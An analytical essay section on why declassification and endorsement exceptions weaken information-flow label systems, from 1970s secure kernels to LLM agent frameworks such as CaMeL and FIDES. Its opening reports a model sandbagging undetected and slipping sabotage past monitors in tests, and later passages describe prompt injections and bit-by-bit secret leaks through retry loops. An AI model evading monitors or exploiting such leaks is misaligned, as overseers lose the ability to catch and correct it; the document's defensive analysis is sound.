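OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to put incriminating information there. In tests that pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected and sometimes got sabotage past OpenAI's monitors. Most of this evidence comes from tests that instructed the model to hide, and OpenAI found Astra better behaved than Sol overall, but it still concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading a model's reasoning. In a reasoning tree, a suspicious passage is a good reason not to endorse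 a subanswer, but finding none is only weak evidence that the subanswer is correct.

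## Why downgrade points became the weakest parts of label systems

The firm's labels don't protect against a mistake in its check of W2's revenue figure. Earlier label systems depended on their exceptions in the same way, and security researchers have argued since the 1970s that these exceptions are the weakest parts of such systems. The evidence is uneven. A few attacks have worked, and researchers have found several flaws by reading code, but much of the rest is argument about things nobody had proved.

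### Trusted subjects and the printer queue

David Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed the best-known model of military secrecy in the early 1970s. Its two main rules are that a process may not read a file classified above its clearance and may not write to a file below its working level. The second rule, which they called the *-property (pronounced "star-property"), stops a process that has read secrets from copying them into a public file.

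Applied strictly, this rule makes declassification impossible. Bell and LaPadula therefore exempted "trusted subjects", processes that can be relied on not to compromise security even when they break the rule. They gave no method for deciding which processes to exempt.

*Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (Rushby, 1981) uses a printer spooler to show how quickly a working system needs exemptions. A spooler stores documents until the printer is free. It has to read documents at every level, so it runs at the highest. If its stored copies are also at the highest level, ordinary users can't check their print jobs' progress. If each copy keeps its owner's level, users can check, but the spooler can't delete the copy after printing, because deleting it counts as writing to a lower level. Designers usually chose the second arrangement and exempted the spooler. KSOS, a secure operating system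 of the period, also exempted its backup programs and parts of its network interface.

Many designers at the time hoped that if they proved a security kernel secure, the rest of the software wouldn't matter, because the kernel is a small core program that enforces the rules on all of it. Rushby objected that this proof isn't enough when trusted processes are exempt from the rules. A trusted process might abuse its privileges, or an untrusted one might get hold of them, so a proof has to cover the kernel and the trusted processes together. But nobody had formally stated what a trusted process must do, or how to combine a proof about it with a proof about the kernel. Rushby concluded that there was no real justification for calling such systems verified.

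Others had already recognised that the kernel was only part of what had to be trusted. Nibaldi's *Specification of a Trusted Computing Base (TCB)* (1979) included in the TCB both the kernel's basic protection and the kinds of service that trusted processes provide. This named everything a verifier had to examine, but it did not supply the missing proof. The team that adapted the model for verifying KSOS split the model's rules more finely, so that a trusted function could break the no-write-down rule while the system still held it to the others.

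Rushby criticizes the lack of proofs and reports no case of an attacker exploiting a trusted process. His criticism applies almost unchanged to a reasoning tree. The proofs behind LLMbda cover its interpreter and every program written in it, but not the accountant or checking program that decides whether W2's figure is correct. The firm would need to state separately what that certifier must establish, and have some reason to think it does so. If the certifier is a model, the firm is in a worse position than KSOS's verifiers, because it can only test the model, while they could read the spooler's code and try to prove something about it.

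### The ACCAT Guard

The ACCAT Guard passed messages between a highly classified computer system and a less classified one. Messages to the more classified system passed freely, but those to the less classified system first appeared on the screen of a "Security Watch Officer", who decided whether to declassify each one.

The Guard ran on the KSOS kernel, which allowed information to flow only upwards. Every downward message therefore had to go through trusted processes that bypassed this rule. The kernel's rule governed only upward messages, which needed little control, while the trusted processes handled the downward messages, which needed the most. Rushby could not see what the kernel had contributed to the Guard's security. He quotes a survey which found that verifying the trusted processes took far more resources than planned.

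This shows that the exceptions took more work to verify than any other part of the Guard. We can't tell whether they were also the part most likely to fail, because Rushby gives no figures on how often the officers released the wrong message. The later studies of human approval give reason to worry about such errors, but they didn't examine guards.

Smith (1994) describes a later design, a mail guard that transfers email between networks at different security levels. Each site defines its own policy as a set of automatic tests on the contents of messages. The developers aimed for high assurance through formal work on the guard's security properties and an underlying system that restricts what each part of the software may do. But since the sites write the tests, this assurance doesn't cover whether a particular test is a good one. A tree that endorses every revenue figure between $40 million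 and $60 million has the same limitation, because its program can apply the range check perfectly even when the range is the wrong thing to check.

### Small trusted programs and loose patterns

Two research systems were designed to keep the trusted part small enough to review. Nickolai Zeldovich and colleagues built HiStar, a 2006 operating system, to minimise the code that users have to trust. One of its applications runs an untrusted virus scanner over private files. The scanner can read the files but can't send anything out, and a wrapper program of roughly a hundred lines controls what leaves.

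Maxwell Krohn and colleagues added labels to ordinary Linux processes in Flume (2007). They adapted an existing wiki with tens of thousands of lines of code and put the security decisions in a separate module of about a thousand lines. They argued that only bugs in the trusted code could then break the security policy, and that such code tends to be small and isolated.

In both systems, very little code needs the power to release data, but the amount of code is a poor guide to how hard the decision is. The officer's judgement in the ACCAT Guard took no code. Endorsing W2's figure takes one line, and nearly all the difficulty is in finding out whether the figure is right.

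In the scripting language Perl, the exception itself is too easy to use. Perl's taint mode marks data from outside the program, such as command-line arguments and the contents of files, as tainted, and blocks its use in risky operations such as running a system command. To clear the taint, the programmer matches the data against a pattern and extracts the part that matched. Perl then treats that part as clean, whatever the pattern was. A pattern that accepts any text clears the taint just as well as one that accepts only the five-digit number the programmer expects.

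This endorsement has no minimum standard. It is also easy to perform by accident, because programmers use the same kind of matching to split up text for ordinary reasons. Someone who only wants to extract the second word of a line also endorses that word. Perl has a setting that keeps the taint on matched text, but the programmer has to switch it on. The mechanism is therefore risky by design, though this is not evidence of how often careless patterns have led to real attacks.

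### Leaks where nobody marked an exception

CaMeL is an agent system in which a privileged model writes code and an interpreter tracks labels. The criticisms of it concern a different part of the system. Garby and colleagues found leaks in places where the designers hadn't intended any exception.

One leak involves a branch that the program doesn't take. Suppose a program starts with a public flag set to "yes" and changes it to "no" only if the customer's bank balance is low. When the balance is low, CaMeL's interpreter labels the flag secret as it makes the change. When the balance is high, the change never happens, so the flag stays public even though its value reveals that the balance is high. A later step can then send an email if the flag is "yes", and the policy check allows it.

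Researchers have known about this problem since the 1970s. LLMbda avoids it by stopping the run at the attempted change. The stop can reveal one bit, such as whether the balance is high, but most label systems accept a leak of that size.

The other leak lets such single bits add up. CaMeL runs its interpreter inside an ordinary Python loop that retries failed attempts. The interpreter tracks labels within each attempt, but nothing tracks them across the loop. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, and the loop carries that fact into the next attempt as if it were public. A program that adapted its question each time could extract the whole secret, one bit per attempt. For a whole-dollar balance below $1,048,576 (2²⁰), twenty attempts would be enough.

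Garby and colleagues also noticed that when a CaMeL program inserts an untrusted value into a longer piece of text, the value becomes trusted. This is in effect an endorsement, but no designer chose it, and an auditor searching for endorsements would not find it.

Although these leaks show that CaMeL's tracking doesn't guarantee what it appears to, they aren't evidence that attackers can easily exploit it. In Garby and colleagues' own banking tests, no attack succeeded against CaMeL with its policy checks on. To use the untaken branch, an attacker would have to get the planning model to write a program of the right shape, which is difficult when the model writes its plan before reading any untrusted text.

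In two runs with the checks off, the planning model wrote code that an attacker could exploit. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, so the model wrote a program that looked up each instruction in the file and called the matching tool. This let whoever wrote the file choose the tools, which separating the two models should have prevented. The code had no flaw in the usual sense, since it did what the user had asked.

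According to Garby and colleagues, the CaMeL developers acknowledge the problem with the retry loop and try to reduce it by censoring error messages before the next attempt. This may well help, but it has no formal guarantee. The developers also call a formal treatment of CaMeL an important direction for further work. Both statements predate the criticism, so neither was a response to the example of the untaken branch.

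The complaint about FIDES, the Microsoft planner, is that its designers deliberately relaxed the rules in two ways. FIDES doesn't track secrets through control flow that depends on data, so its confidentiality guarantee covers copying a secret but not acting on one. In the revenue tree, the guarantee wouldn't cover a parent that sent an extra public subquestion only when the headcount was above 250. FIDES also has an option to let a policy admit an untrusted yes or no.

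Garby and colleagues accept that each of these choices is defensible, but object that an auditor can't tell from a finished run which exceptions were intended. They don't demonstrate an attack on FIDES.

Garby and colleagues are also comparing these systems with their own, which has boundaries too. Their model assumes that all data sources are inside the program. But in the benchmark runs, a layer of ordinary Python, which the proofs don't cover, converts the bank's data into a form that LLMbda can read and writes the results back.

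These cases complicate the claim that downgrade points are the weakest parts of label systems. The two attacks that got past Randori, the agent written in LLMbda, went through explicit endorsements. But the three flaws in CaMeL were in ordinary tracking and at the edge of the tracked system. An auditor who had examined only CaMeL's policies, where its designers put their exceptions, would have missed them.

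### Why exceptions are hard to secure

Exceptions are difficult partly because they depend on what a program is for. Noninterference forbids certain kinds of influence whatever the program's purpose, so it is the same for a bank and a voting system. An endorsement, however, is justified only by an expectation specific to the system. Cecchetti's examples are a payment service, which should ensure that senders have authorised their transactions, and a password service, which should ensure that users come up with their own guesses. He notes that traditional label systems give strong integrity guarantees only when nothing is endorsed, although real systems need endorsement. For the revenue tree, the expectation is that W2's figure matches the firm's actual revenue, which is not part of any general theorem about labels.

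Even a rule that ignores purpose can be hard to define. Garby and colleagues compare two small programs that use untrusted values u₁ and u₂. Both return a trusted result, which is u₂ if u₁ is true and empty otherwise.

- One program endorses u₁ and tests it, then endorses u₂ only if the test succeeds. The attacker's value decides whether the second endorsement happens.
- The other program uses u₁ to choose the result and then endorses whatever it has chosen. This endorsement always happens.

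A rule against letting attackers trigger endorsements would reject the program that tests u₁ first and accept the other, although both produce the same results. Sabelfeld and Sands argue that a good definition of security should treat programs that behave the same way alike. Garby and colleagues see no way to define their rule in terms of a program's behavior unless the endorsement itself counts as observable. A firm that adopted such a rule for its reasoning tree would have the same problem, since a designer could avoid a rejection by rewriting the parent's program without changing any of its answers.

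The rules also restrict who can influence a value, but they don't check whether the value is correct. The robustness and transparency conditions can both hold when W2 returns a false figure from a public PDF, as long as the firm decides to endorse it without outside influence. The false payment request got past Randori in this way, and one of the two attacks that succeeded in the CaMeL developers' own tests was of the same kind. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, including the attacker's text. FIDES had the same problem with the reviews, as did Tacit, an agent system that tracks permissions through the types of the programming language Scala.

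Garby and colleagues take the agreement between four separately built systems as a sign that such cases are a limit of the whole approach, but the evidence for this is weaker than the agreement makes it seem. AgentDojo scored the repeated text as a successful attack, but the user wanted a review quoted, so this case is partly a fault in the benchmark. The payment case is a real failure, and it appeared in two of the four systems. It also matters most for a reasoning tree, because a worker that reports what a document says is doing its job even when the document is false.

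### How exceptions multiply and go unnoticed

People add exceptions because strict labels stop them from getting work done. The printer spooler was an early example, and the effect can be measured in the agent systems of 2026. TypeGuard, which enforces label policies through Haskell's type system, completed 15 of 21 tasks in AgentDojo's Slack environment without its policies and 8 with them. CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions. TypeGuard's developers observed that many of the tasks require flows that no secure policy would allow, and suggested asking the user to confirm those flows (Garby et al.).

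This pressure pushes only toward broader exceptions. A blocked task produces an error that somebody notices and wants to fix. When an exception is too broad, the task finishes, and nobody has a reason to examine the exception before an attacker does. Sabelfeld and Sands propose that a sensible definition of security should never count a secure program as insecure because a declassification was added. Under such a definition, each added exception weakens the guarantee without producing a new failure. A programmer who keeps adding exceptions will eventually satisfy the definition, but the guarantee may by then be worth very little.

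A reasoning tree would face this pressure at every level. Whenever the parent's program rejects an untrusted subanswer, the easiest fix is to endorse it. A designer can resist this by counting endorsements and asking for a written reason for each one.

Other exceptions are never counted. The recomposition prompt in Radhakrishnan and colleagues' tree instructed the parent to defer to its subanswers, which endorsed all of them without marking any. CaMeL's handling of inserted text matters here because a tree builds most of its prompts by inserting text. If a parent's program inserts W2's figure into a subquestion and treats the whole subquestion as its own trusted text, the next worker will also trust it. In a tree built without labels, every such insertion is an unmarked endorsement.

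A marked exception can even let an unmarked one go undetected. Sabelfeld and Sands show this with a method called delimited release, in which the programmer lists the expressions that a program may reveal. A program passes if any two runs that agree on the values of those expressions look the same to an outsider. Suppose the list contains only a hash of a password, a scrambled version that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. If no other password has the same hash, two runs that agree on the hash must have the same password. The definition therefore never compares that password with a different one, and a program that reveals the hash and then the password itself can pass. The definition misses this leak because it ignores the computation needed to reverse the hash, which is what made the hash safe to release.

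Sabelfeld and Sands call the missing property "non-occlusion", which means that an exception should not mask other leaks. The program with the number 42, discussed earlier under qualified robustness, fails in the same way. For a tree, this is a reason to test what the firm publishes as well as checking whether each release is on the approved list.

Small releases can also add up to a large secret, as in CaMeL's retry loop and the ten-run search for the headcount. Even two releases can be enough, and Garby and colleagues give the example of a value encrypted with a random key. Releasing the encrypted value reveals nothing at the time, but releasing the key later reveals the value. They mention this as an obstacle to defining security by what an observer learns at each exception.

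The same thing could happen to the firm without an attacker. Suppose it publishes revenue per employee as exactly $204,000 while its revenue is still confidential. Many combinations of revenue and headcount fit that ratio. A month later, it publishes revenue of $51 million, and anyone can divide that by the first figure to get a headcount of 250. A certifier who considered each release separately might reasonably have approved both. To prevent this, the tree would need a record of past releases that every certifier consults, including certifiers in other trees that use the same ledger.

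A parent that is a single model call avoids CaMeL's problem with untaken branches in its own reasoning, because its reply carries the label of everything in its context, whichever way the reasoning went. The problem returns when a program decides which subquestions to send, because a system that labels only the messages it sends will miss what skipping a subquestion reveals.

### The case for having a weakest part

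Many designers would accept most of these criticisms and still defend the arrangement. If a proof covers every ordinary flow of information, the remaining risk must lie in the exceptions and in the assumptions behind the proof, so the exceptions are the weakest parts almost by definition. The alternative is a system in which any line of code, or any sentence in a model's context, might release a secret or corrupt an answer, and a reviewer would not know where to start.

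Rushby wanted to keep trusted functions but separate them from a kernel that imposed one policy on everything, so that each could have rules suited to its job. In his preferred design, each user has a separate machine, and the machines can share files only through a dedicated file server. The server runs one program, which is the only thing a verifier has to study. Separate components could also share a single processor if the kernel did nothing except keep them apart. He admitted that working out the right rules for each component would be hard, but argued that the same interactions between components exist in a conventional system and are just less visible there.

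One of his examples is close to a reasoning tree. A device sits between a computer and a network and encrypts everything the computer sends. The part that receives the unencrypted data is too complex to verify. It passes the data to an encryption unit, but it also has to pass some addressing information around that unit, because the network can't deliver a packet whose address is encrypted. This bypass is a downgrade point, and faulty software could leak secrets through it. The designers therefore put a small program called a censor on the bypass to check that whatever comes through looks like ordinary addressing information.

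The censor doesn't close the channel completely, since software could still hide a few bits in a valid-looking address, but it reduces the rate to one the designers consider acceptable. Another advantage is that no other software in the device has to be correct for the device to be secure. W3 could be set up the same way in the revenue tree. It would read the private ledger but could send output only through a small program that accepts one whole number. Like the censor, the program would limit how much W3 could reveal, but it wouldn't show that the number was the headcount.

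Concentrating the risk also makes better use of reviewers. Suppose a tree has forty subanswers and an accountant has two hours to review them. If any subanswer could corrupt the conclusion, the accountant has three minutes for each. Labels showing that only three need endorsement would give the accountant forty minutes for each, which is enough to compare a revenue figure with bank receipts. The failures in Randori fit this view reasonably well, because both went through an endorsement that a reviewer could have found in the program and questioned. Finding CaMeL's leaks, by contrast, required a close study of its interpreter.

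The defence depends on the exceptions being few and narrow. Flume's module was a small part of its wiki, and the censor had one simple job. But in the ACCAT Guard, every message in the sensitive direction went through the exception, so the kernel had little ordinary traffic to protect. A reasoning tree can be in either position. If the firm trusts its workers, W2's figure and the final answer are the only exceptions, and the labels are enough for everything else. Otherwise, every subanswer has to go through an exception. The labels still record where each figure came from, but whether the answer is right depends entirely on the certifiers.
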